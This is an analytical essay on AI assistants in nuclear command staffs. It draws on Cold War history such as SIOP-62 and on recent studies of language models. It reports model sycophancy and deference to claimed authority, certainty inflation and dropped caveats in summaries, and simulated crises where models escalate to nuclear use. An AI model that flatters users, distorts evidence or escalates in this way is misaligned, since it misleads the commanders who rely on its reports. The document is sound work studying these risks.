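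When the Air Force retested its launch officers after the cheating scandal, about 96 percent passed. The scandal is therefore much better evidence that commanders did not know what their crews knew than that the crews could not operate their missiles. Honest scores in the low nineties would have shown which procedures crews found difficult, and trainers could have worked on them. The near-perfect scores removed that information and also concealed fear and low morale.

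An assistant writing a readiness report from those scores would probably have said that crew proficiency was excellent. But software could also have checked whether the scores were plausible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 30 questions and a well-trained officer gets each one right 97 percent of the time. The chance of a perfect score is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 percent, so about 76 of 190 officers should get one. If 170 do, either the test is too easy or something is wrong. A spreadsheet could run this check, but only if someone above the crews wanted the result.

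### What language models leave out

Researchers have tested language models on scientific papers, medical reports, company filings and public opinions. None of the tests used nuclear staffs or their documents, so the measured rates may not apply to nuclear command. But each test examined a task that staff officers do every day.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a chain of staff layers. Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports as paraphrases, news versions or simpler text. Another model then judged whether each rewrite had changed the certainty of the original. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did. Certainty shifted in 12.5 to 75 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model and task, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to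 raise it as to lower it.

Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output five times. With radiology text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of sentences more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so extra layers do not always make the problem worse. The models changed certainty less often when they rewrote whole documents instead of single sentences. They changed it in 15 to 25 percent of the claims from academic abstracts and only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in radiology reports, although Belem and colleagues had not validated this measure as thoroughly.

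In news rewriting, instructing models to preserve the meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported only cut the share of distorted sentences from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors were about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. That would remove the overall tilt towards confidence, but a commander who relies on one wrong sentence is not helped by an opposite error elsewhere. Larger models were not consistently better, though the study did not include the strongest ones on sale by late 2026.

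Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether information lost in a summary changes a decision. They had a model condense management's discussion of results in 300 quarterly company filings to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models then judged whether the company's prospects were good, bad or neutral, once from the original and once from the summary. The verdict changed in 31.5 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent when the same models read the original twice.

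The missing material was mostly context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. When the researchers added missing context back to the summaries that had changed the verdict, 37 percent of them returned to the original verdict, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or routine facts. The readers were models. Human officers might notice more of the gaps, or they might notice fewer because every fact in such a summary can be true.

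AI summaries represent minority views somewhat less well than majority ones. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites work from 2023 that found this in summaries of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, then scored how well each summary captured each person's view on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans', by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps are small, but randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. A lone dissenter on a staff of thirty could face a larger gap, because the study found that rarer opinions were easier to overlook.

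The fairest comparison for an assistant's summaries is with human ones, which are far from perfect. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared experts' summaries of medical articles with those of ten models that companies have since replaced. The odds of a sweeping conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. However, the experts were writing for a respected medical journal's digest, probably with more time than a staff officer has. Nobody has published the same comparison for military staffs.

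### Telling the boss what the boss thinks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or say what the user seems to want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions on topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and on average every model gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning.

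Participants who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the chatbot, although 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that they would move apart. The advice was slanted, but it still contained facts and objections that people had not considered. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit almost disappeared.

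These results are a good reason not to assume that a flattering assistant will drive a commander to extremes. But Conlon and Schwardmann think users corrected for the slant because they expected it. On a staff, the person who reads a draft is often not the person who requested it. An officer might tell the assistant that the commander prefers to disperse the bombers, and ask for the advantages and disadvantages. The commander would get a draft that leans towards dispersal without knowing what the officer had typed, and might take it as independent support.

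An assistant may slant its answers further when a view comes from someone of high rank. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the prompt attributed the hint to a qualified physician, accuracy fell from about 60 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. It fell much less when the prompt attributed the same hint to a first-year student. Larger models may resist such hints better, and a physician's opinion is usually better evidence than a student's. But a model that defers to a general's guess in the same way would repeat the mistake of the KGB officers in London.

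A command could easily test whether the commander's preferences affect the assistant's drafts. Its staff could give the assistant the same sixty reports twice, saying the first time that the commander favours dispersal and the second time that the commander opposes it. Any difference between the two drafts would come from the stated preference or from chance, and repeating the test a few times would show which.

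### Three reports or one?

A summary can mislead even when it keeps every caveat, if it hides how many sources the evidence came from. Suppose that the odds of an attack in the coming days are 1 to 1,000 before any reports arrive. Three reports then describe preparations, and each is the kind of report that is ten times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the three are independent, their effects multiply:

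Odds of attack = 1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1/1

These are even odds, or a probability of 50 percent. If all three reports repeat one source, only the first adds anything:

Odds of attack = 1/1,000 × 10 = 1/100

That is a probability of about 1 percent. The reports are identical in the two cases, and the only difference is where they came from.

Now suppose an assistant writes: "Diplomatic, military and allied reporting all point to preparations for an attack." The sentence is accurate, easy to read and compatible with either answer. A source record would let the commander tell them apart:

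| Report | Immediate source | Original observer |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy cable | Conversation on Monday | A railway worker |
| Regional command's assessment | The embassy cable | The same railway worker |
| Allied intelligence report | A paid informant | The same railway worker |

With this record, the assistant could instead write that one railway worker reported the preparations and that two later reports repeated the claim. The commander would then look for a second observer.

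American intelligence made a mistake of this kind before the Iraq war. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the claim about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him. Another source seemed to support the claim, but the analysts who used his report did not know that the agency had already labelled him a fabricator.

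Language models can make the same mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims when given one news report as evidence and 90 percent when given three identical reprints from different outlets. A note explaining that the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much better to the note, accepting none of the claims when it came with identical reprints. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini accepted all the claims without a note and 36 percent with one.

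Rewording is a particular problem because assistants reword everything. A program that Metales and colleagues used to find copied articles caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that language models had rewritten. If three commands each run the embassy cable through an assistant, a later search for matching text will probably miss that their reports share a source. Staff would have to record the origin of each claim when it enters the system and keep that record attached through every rewrite. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that several AI agents sharing a model or a document store may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

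Telling an assistant to count each source once can make its estimates less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using artificial cases in which two sources each produced three reports and the correct probability was known. Counting each source once was right when its reports were pure copies. When the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. They became less accurate with it, because both followed it perfectly and discarded real evidence.

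Those two models could weigh dependent reports because the researchers had told them how dependent the reports were, which a real staff would rarely know. Two analysts who study the same satellite image may make different mistakes, so their agreement counts as more than one report but less than two. In one of Shao and colleagues' intermediate cases, three agreeing reports from one source counted as about 1.7 independent ones. With that weight in the example above, the odds of attack would be about 1 to 20. An accurate summary might have to give the whole range, from 1 to 100 up to even odds, and explain that the answer depends on whether the allied informant is the same railway worker.

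Secrecy will sometimes prevent anyone from finding out whether two reports come from the same source. Intelligence services protect their informants, and two services may give the same person different code names. The source should then be marked "unknown", and the assistant should not assume that the reports are independent. If it did, it would produce the most alarming answer where the evidence is hardest to check.

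### Letting the commander look underneath

An assistant could also undo some of the filtering. March and Simon's problem arises because the reader of a conclusion cannot examine the evidence behind it, and software is good at searching evidence. A commander with ten spare minutes could ask for the satellite analyst's original wording, a list of the reports the summary left out, or the name of anyone who disagreed. Before such tools existed, a staff could need most of a day to find these things, so commanders seldom asked.

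The most promising use of an assistant is to recover written dissent. In October 2002 a secret American intelligence estimate included the State Department's view that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A public version released that month reduced the disagreement to the words "most analysts". With an assistant, anyone with access to the secret text could have asked who disagreed and received a good answer in seconds.

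The wording of a staff's request also affects what a summary preserves. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a prompt telling the model to preserve conflicts did best at keeping disagreements and naming who held each view. If one source claims 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, the reader needs both figures, because an average would match neither. In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking the model to keep the context of each point reduced the share of changed verdicts from 31.5 to 21.2 percent. A program that compared two models' summaries and checked their disagreements against the filing reduced that share slightly further, to 19.5 percent. These gains are useful, but about one verdict in five still changed.

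But a senior officer who bypasses the staff takes on the staff's work. In August 1940, for example, Winston Churchill asked to see original intelligence reports instead of digests, and even then an aide had to choose which ones mattered. In March 1941 he read decoded messages about German tank divisions that had set off from the Balkans towards Poland and then turned back. He concluded that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union, well before his intelligence staffs agreed on it. A few weeks later, another decoded message described Rommel's troops in Libya as exhausted and short of supplies. It encouraged Churchill to press for an early offensive, which failed in June. The message was genuine, but German shortages did not mean a hurried British attack would succeed.

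A commander with a search tool would run the same risk with far more documents. An intercepted remark can seem more real than an assessment, although the analysts who wrote the assessment may already have considered and discounted the remark. The assistant may also make many weak reports look persuasive. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to treat more evidence as stronger evidence and inferred unsupported links more often than people did. A commander who asked for everything that pointed to an attack would get a long list, and might defer to it because a machine had compiled it.

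The risk is lowest when the commander follows up a search by asking a person. A commander who finds the line about cloud cover can telephone the analyst, who can explain whether it matters. If the commander changes the plan because of that line alone, nobody with the relevant knowledge has checked the decision. There may be time for such calls in a crisis that lasts days. But Shanahan warns that leaders in a crisis may be too pressed to ask what part AI played in the intelligence behind a recommendation, so in the fastest cases a staff could not rely on the commander's questions to catch mistakes.

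Search is also limited to what somebody wrote down, and better software would not change that. The KGB's cables from London contained the indicators but not the officers' disbelief, and Malmstrom's training records contained scores but not the text messages. An assistant with access to every official document in either organisation would have found little open dissent.

Staffs could ask whoever writes each report to add a line on what the evidence probably means and how sure they are. An assistant might make doubts easier to raise. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with groups whose members differed in rank, in which AI-written counterarguments left junior members more satisfied and less marginalised because they did not have to take the social risk of disagreeing themselves. But it also warns that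 junior members can end up worse off if the group ignores the intervention. An officer who expects to suffer for expressing doubt will leave the line blank, and an assistant that summarises the reports may then say that nobody objected.

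## How would interservice rivalry and an AI assistant affect each other?

Interservice rivalry is the competition among armed services for missions, budgets and influence over plans. It is one form of the conflicting interests that Sagan found in nuclear forces. Officers' loyalty to their service can affect the plan itself as well as what they report.

The best-documented example is SIOP-62 (Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962), the first integrated American plan for nuclear war, which a new staff in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote in 1960. The plan rested on many estimates, such as the chance that a bomb would be a dud, and these estimates also affected how many weapons each service could justify buying. An AI planning assistant would work with similar estimates, and could either hide them in fluent prose or show every service how much depended on them.

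### Who would write the plan?

American nuclear policy in the 1950s favoured the Air Force, whose bombers were the main means of delivering the weapons. According to the Cato Institute (2013), the Air Force's budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960. By then the Navy was about to send its first Polaris missile submarines on patrol, and the two services were competing for the nuclear mission.

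Commanders still chose their own nuclear targets and compared their choices once a year. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told President Eisenhower that this process had no referee, and that the Navy planned to deliver some of its warheads only about fifteen days into a war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Gates had already held fifteen meetings with the Joint Chiefs on the subject. He wanted a single plan and thought only Strategic Air Command, which had elaborate computers, could write it. Eisenhower replied that the original mistake was not creating a single armed service in 1947.

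The Air Force had first asked for a unified strategic command. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls advising the service to stop seeking control of the Polaris submarines, because the demand would provoke "strong and emotional opposition". He suggested pushing instead for a single plan, written by a joint staff in Omaha, where Strategic Air Command had its headquarters. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, reluctantly agreed.

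Gates's draft directive of August 1960, attached to *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, gave Power a second job as director of target planning, with a deputy from another service. When commands disagreed, Power would decide so that the staff could finish the plan, then report the disagreement to the Joint Chiefs. He would therefore often be judging disputes involving his own command.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, spent two hours arguing against the proposal in front of Eisenhower. In Burke's account, which the State Department published as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, he said that Strategic Air Command and the Joint Staff in Washington would produce completely different target lists. He added that if the Joint Chiefs' own organisation could not write the plan, the Chiefs would have great difficulty checking it. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired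 the Joint Chiefs, said the Navy would wreck the scheme. Eisenhower broadly sided with Gates but put off a final decision until the services had seen and analysed a first plan.

Burke spoke more freely the next day to the Navy's civilian head, William Franke. According to the National Security Archive's *Admiral Burke's Conversation with Secretary Franke* (1960), he compared naval officers on the Omaha staff to a bug in a piece of plastic, with no control over the plastic. He expected "thousands and thousands of Minutemen", the Air Force's new land-based missiles, and thought no one could stop this because only Strategic Air Command would have the figures. He wanted the Joint Chiefs to get the command's punched cards and computer tapes. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960), Burke reports asking Gates for all the data, including raw and working data, and Gates agreed.

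By November the staff had 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines. These figures come from *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (Blackburn, 1960), a Navy memorandum meant to persuade the Army to take a larger part. All the division chiefs were Air Force officers.

### How much damage was enough?

The directive called for a 90 percent probability of severe damage to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and to major control centres. In large cities, planners needed the same probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space. They also needed at least 75 percent assurance that the necessary weapons would reach each target.

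The staff went well beyond that minimum. Assurance of delivery averaged 85 percent, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), and Blackburn complained of figures as high as 97 percent for some 200 aim points. The number of bombers needed rises steeply at high assurance levels. If each bomber had an even chance of arriving, two would give 75 percent assurance that at least one got through, but 85 percent would take three and 97 percent would take six. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, described high assurance levels as "the flat part of the curve".

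Under the finished plan, the forces on alert would have sent 1,706 nuclear weapons against 725 targets, and the full force would have sent more than 3,200 against 1,060 targets. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) reports that a city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons. The bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945 had a yield of about 22 kilotons. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

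*The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Rosenberg, gave the first detailed account of how this happened. According to the summary in Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2018), Rosenberg emphasised the growing power and independence of Strategic Air Command. Intelligence estimates encouraged the Air Force to demand weapons for an ever longer list of targets, and the other services could not restrain it. Admiral Roy Johnson, who became Power's deputy in Omaha, said more bluntly that overkill had built up the command's prestige and created the need for "a larger budget" (quoted in Burr, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, 2007).

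Johnson was a Navy man, and ambition is only part of the explanation. The criteria followed an earlier study whose conclusions Eisenhower had approved. Even Burke conceded that planners had so little data on the new missiles that backing up each one with a bomber was probably reasonable.

### How a few percentage points add a third weapon

If each weapon has a chance p of doing the required damage, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is:

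1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each weapon has a 0.7 chance (p) of destroying its target, two weapons have a 0.91 chance, which meets a requirement of 0.9. If p is 0.6, two weapons reach only 0.84, so planners need a third, which raises the chance to 0.94. Across 1,000 targets, the lower estimate adds 1,000 weapons. Two weapons are enough only if p is at least about 0.68, so an estimate just below that adds a third weapon to every target. Raising the estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't reduce the number of weapons, because each target still needs two.

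The services fought over the figures used to calculate p. Strategic Air Command's history lists their disputes during work on the next plan, SIOP-63. The command wanted to assume that 5 percent of bombs would be duds, while most of the other representatives wanted 2 percent. It also wanted to subtract 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles that an aircraft flew through unknown defences. A second deduction, which planners called the clobber factor, would subtract another 1 percent for every 100 miles of low flying to allow for unknown flight hazards. Most of the other representatives wanted neither deduction.

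None of these differences looks large. But consider a bomber that flies 600 nautical miles at low level through unknown defences, and suppose that everything else gives it a 0.72 chance of success, which is an invented figure. The two sides' estimates are then:

Most other representatives: 0.72 × 0.98 = 0.71

Strategic Air Command: 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.60

Power kept the 5 percent dud rate, halved the deduction for unknown defences and dropped the clobber factor. Applied to this bomber, the three sets of figures give:

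| Figures used | One weapon | Two weapons | Weapons needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Air Command's | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Power's rulings | 0.66 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Most other representatives' | 0.71 | 0.91 | 2 |

Power's rulings moved the estimate more than halfway towards the other side, but in this example the plan would still have needed the third weapon.

Power did not always back his own command. He overruled its representative on missile warheads, choosing a dud rate of 2.7 percent instead of 5 percent. He may have sincerely preferred caution, since he thought it better to underestimate what American forces could do than to overestimate it.

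Pessimistic figures for a weapon can help the service that owns it by justifying buying more once the weapon has a target, but they can also hurt that service by causing planners to give the target to someone else. The ground rules in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, circulated by Blouin and Ingelido, gave a lower assumed chance of delivery to aircraft that could not operate in all weather. The Atlantic and Pacific commands, which contributed carrier aircraft, objected to how planners calculated this weather factor. Power accused the Atlantic Command of trying to improve the "bookkeeping".

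### What Kistiakowsky found in Omaha

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, reviewed the plan with two colleagues in November 1960. One of them, George Rathjens, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* that the Navy had instigated the review because it feared the plan would strengthen the Air Force.

Kistiakowsky concluded in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff had followed its directives. He called the plan the best that could be expected and recommended putting it into effect, but he wanted the government to review the damage criteria before the next plan. Censors have removed parts of his report. According to Strategic Air Command's history, he thought the criteria might lead to overkill and require large forces.

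Kistiakowsky was also sceptical of the staff's computers. The briefers had stressed that their method was objective, but he found that it relied on judgment at so many steps that the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two important parts of the plan by machine and then redone them by judgment. The system for ranking targets had a similar weakness. Planners scored military targets on one scale and cities on another, and because the two were incompatible, they invented a third scale, called omega points. Burke wrote that these points had "no real mathematical validity".

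Kistiakowsky warned that the method could distort future budgets. If planners applied it to the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack, they could assign the weapons inefficiently and then obtain "evidence" (his quotation marks) that the country had too few.

A member of the review team told WGBH that the team's report visibly upset Eisenhower. But in early December, Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders approved the plan in Omaha after long briefings. They had not studied it themselves, and the target list was not yet available. Burke accepted the approval because Navy officers had worked on the plan and because he expected new directives for the next one. SIOP-62 took effect in April 1961.

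### Who controls what today?

The creation of US Strategic Command in 1992 formally settled the old dispute over who writes the plan. This joint command, which officers from either service can lead, replaced Strategic Air Command and took over the planning staff's work. But the services still control most of the equipment.

Admiral Correll described the arrangement to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, before he became head of Strategic Command (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). A centre at Strategic Command sets requirements and engineering standards for the NC3 systems that the services and defence agencies provide, but it does not buy them, and Correll did not think it should. The Air Force's Global Strike Command is Strategic Command's single point of contact for 68 percent of its nuclear command and control systems, as well as for the bombers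 and land-based missiles.

Responsibility for missile warning is also divided. Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the overall warning and assessment system, according to the committee's questions, while Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines their data. Correll said that if Strategic Command and a service disagreed about an NC3 system, he could take the matter to a senior council and ultimately to the deputy secretary of defense. He also said that the centre's leaders had reached consensus in regular meetings, though as a nominee seeking confirmation he had little reason to describe disputes.

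Rivalry could arise along these divisions, but they are not evidence that it distorts nuclear plans now. Conventional-nuclear integration gives more commands a stake in those plans and may create new disagreements about whose figures to use.

### What an assistant could hide or reveal

Nobody has published a study of armed services using AI assistants against one another, so we have to infer the likely effects from the interservice disputes of the 1960s and from how such tools work.

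An assistant could hide an assumption without anyone intending it. If asked for a one-page summary of the bomber example, it might write that three weapons per target meet the 90 percent requirement. That is correct using Strategic Air Command's figures, but the reader would not learn that two weapons are enough using the other side's figures. If an officer asked the assistant to reconcile the two estimates, it might average 0.6 and 0.7 to get 0.65. That looks neutral, but two weapons would then reach only 88 percent, so every target would still need a third.

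The assistant could instead find each service's figures in the planning documents, have a specialised program rerun the plan with each set, and report all the results and why they differ. It could also show how the assumptions combine. In the example, no single concession from Strategic Air Command's figures removes the third weapon, but dropping both deductions for losses in flight narrowly does. A committee that debated the factors one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

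The services might build rival assistants, each drawing on its own service's test results, doctrine and past studies. The Navy did something similar by hand in 1960, when it began developing its own points system for targets to compete with the one in Omaha. Assistants would make such work much faster. A commander who could inspect the data behind both answers would benefit from having two. If each service kept its data to itself, the commander would have two confidently worded papers and little basis for choosing between them.

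An assistant would also help each service write better advocacy with less effort. In 1959 an Air Force staff officer asked a research office to search the records of a dispute ten years earlier for a quotation in which the Navy condemned the Air Force's "inhuman and indiscriminate bombing" plans. His note survives with Burke's *CNO Personal Letter No. 5* (1958). An assistant with access to the archive could find the quotation in seconds and draft the memorandum around it. Reviewers would save less time because they would have more papers to check. Burke complained in 1960 that the Joint Chiefs would have three days to review a plan that took a staff three months to prepare.

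If the services shared one assistant, they would probably compete over its settings, such as which documents it searches, which reliability figures it uses by default and who can see the records of its use. Strategic Air Command won the planning job partly because it already had the computers, and the organisation that hosts a shared assistant could gain a similar advantage. Officers may take a disagreement about a major communications system to the deputy secretary, but few would do the same for a default dud rate, even if it helped to add a thousand weapons to the plan.

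A shared record of assumptions could make this bargaining visible. The appendix to Strategic Air Command's history is a rough version of such a record. It lists disputed factors, who took which side and how Power ruled, but the published text does not give the number of weapons that each ruling added. An assistant could keep such a list up to date and calculate that number. Services would still bargain, and some might agree on figures by telephone before entering them, but the Joint Chiefs would at least see how many weapons the recorded compromises added.

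### The case for rivalry

Some scholars think competition among the services is useful. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT who wrote *The Polaris System Development* (1972), argued that rivalry gives civilian leaders information and choices that a united military might keep from them. Owen Cote argued in a 1996 doctoral thesis on the Navy's missiles that competition can also push a service to innovate.

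Polaris is their main example. To win a larger part of the nuclear mission, the Navy had to offer something bombers and land-based missiles lacked, and a submarine hidden at sea was much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. An Air Force with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would have had less reason to pay for such a system.

The Navy's self-interest also helped expose the faults of SIOP-62. Gates and naval officers asked nearly all the questions at the December briefing. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands objected that the damage estimates counted blast but not fire or radiation. With those effects included, planners could have assigned fewer weapons to each target.

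Exposing these faults did little to correct them. When the Navy sent Power the results of its own war game of SIOP-62 in August 1961, he complained that civilian organisations had seen secret information. He then stopped his staff's war games between opposing teams and had the material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans but let commanders keep evaluating the parts of the plans that concerned them. The Navy also argued for "finite deterrence", a much smaller nuclear force, but more powerful interests blocked the idea, according to the National Security Archive. SIOP-63 offered more options mainly because the Kennedy administration demanded them. Even then, the Pacific Command's representative complained that the planning methods had hardly changed.

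Rival services also criticize selectively. The Navy's commands, for example, attacked a weather factor that counted against their own aircraft. Sapolsky found that the Polaris office used its celebrated management charts partly to impress outsiders and discourage them from interfering. A service could use a polished AI analysis for the same purpose.

Still, a single shared assistant might remove a useful check. If Air Force and Navy planners both started from its default estimate of 0.6, both might fail to calculate what happens at 0.7. Using several models would not fully solve this, because different models can share errors. The services could reduce the problem by keeping a common record of assumptions but still doing their own analyses. Each would need access to the others' data, as Burke demanded in 1960, and someone with authority over all of them would have to act on what they found.

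## Do language models bring a tendency to escalate into the plans they draft?

Although the Air Force and the Navy disagreed in 1960 about whose weapons should hit which targets, some political scientists argue that armed services share a preference for attacking over defending. If they are right, an assistant that leans towards escalation would be used by a staff that already leans the same way. It is therefore more useful to compare the assistant's plans with what real officers would have written than with what an ideally cautious staff would write.

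In simulated crises, language models' use of nuclear weapons has ranged from almost never to almost always. Much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the simulation.

### Do armed forces prefer to attack?

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces have organisational reasons to favour the offensive. An attacker chooses the time and place and can follow a prepared plan, while a defender has to react to the attacker's. Offensive campaigns also justify larger budgets, and their complexity makes it harder for civilians to interfere. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder asked why France, Germany and Russia all opened the First World War with attacks that failed. Part of his answer was that attacking suited their general staffs. French officers, for example, wanted to protect the standing army from politicians who preferred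 to rely on reservists, and an offensive doctrine seemed to require professionals.

Critics have found important exceptions. Elizabeth Kier argued in *Imagining War* (1997) that the French army planned to fight defensively in the 1930s because its officers believed conscripts with only one year's service could do nothing else. Scott Sagan pointed out in 1986 that the attacks of 1914 also had strategic reasons, because France and Russia each needed the other to attack Germany quickly. Posen himself found that civilians could overrule the military when they felt threatened, as when British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to buy fighters as well as bombers.

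Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), found that American military advisers were no keener than civilians to enter a war, but wanted to use more force than civilians did once it had begun. The Cuban missile crisis doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The Joint Chiefs pressed for a large air strike, but President Kennedy and several civilian advisers also leaned towards a strike on the first day. A real staff probably moderately prefers forceful options, though how much depends on its mission and how far a crisis has gone.

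### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, since replaced by newer ones, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action by its severity:

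Score = 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 (de-escalation) to 6 (nuclear attack)

A de-escalating action therefore scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so a country would need thirty de-escalating actions to cancel out one attack. Scores did not fall significantly over the two weeks in any combination. But GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose one in at most about 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm chose one in about 7 percent.

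The average score does not reflect this difference. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 scored 20.9 and the untrained GPT-4 scored 19.1, although nuclear attacks made up a share of GPT-4's actions more than thirty times as large. GPT-3.5 scored higher because it took about twice as many actions, and roughly half of its score came from posturing.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three GPT models then each simulated 80 games. The game offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and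 GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon pick targets.

Instructions sometimes had unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities in the game, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too readily, and their choices hardly changed when the researchers described them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths.

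In a December 2023 wargame at George Mason University, the human players were more aggressive than GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a team of people and GPT-4 separately advised on the same Taiwan crisis. The people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and sent escorts through a blockade, while GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures. The players representing China backed down against the human team but attacked Taiwan's outlying islands against GPT-4. This was a single wargame, and the "Chinese" players were Americans who had taken part in some of the human team's conversations. The result is weak evidence that threats work, but it is a reason not to treat a low escalation score as proof of good advice.

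### Payne's crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them.

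Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for withdrawal or concession. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

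GPT-5.2 escalated to the level of tactical nuclear use more often in games with a deadline. It did so in all eight of them, compared with one of its six open-ended games. Its share of wins also rose from zero to 75 percent. But the deadline games had different stories, such as an imminent enemy first strike or a plot to overthrow the government, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, as Payne acknowledges. The deadlines staff officers face, such as the time of a briefing, also have much lower stakes than those in the games.

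The rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. The models were told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". One of the two leaders had a written profile describing him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model's boasts of unpredictability partly reflected that profile.

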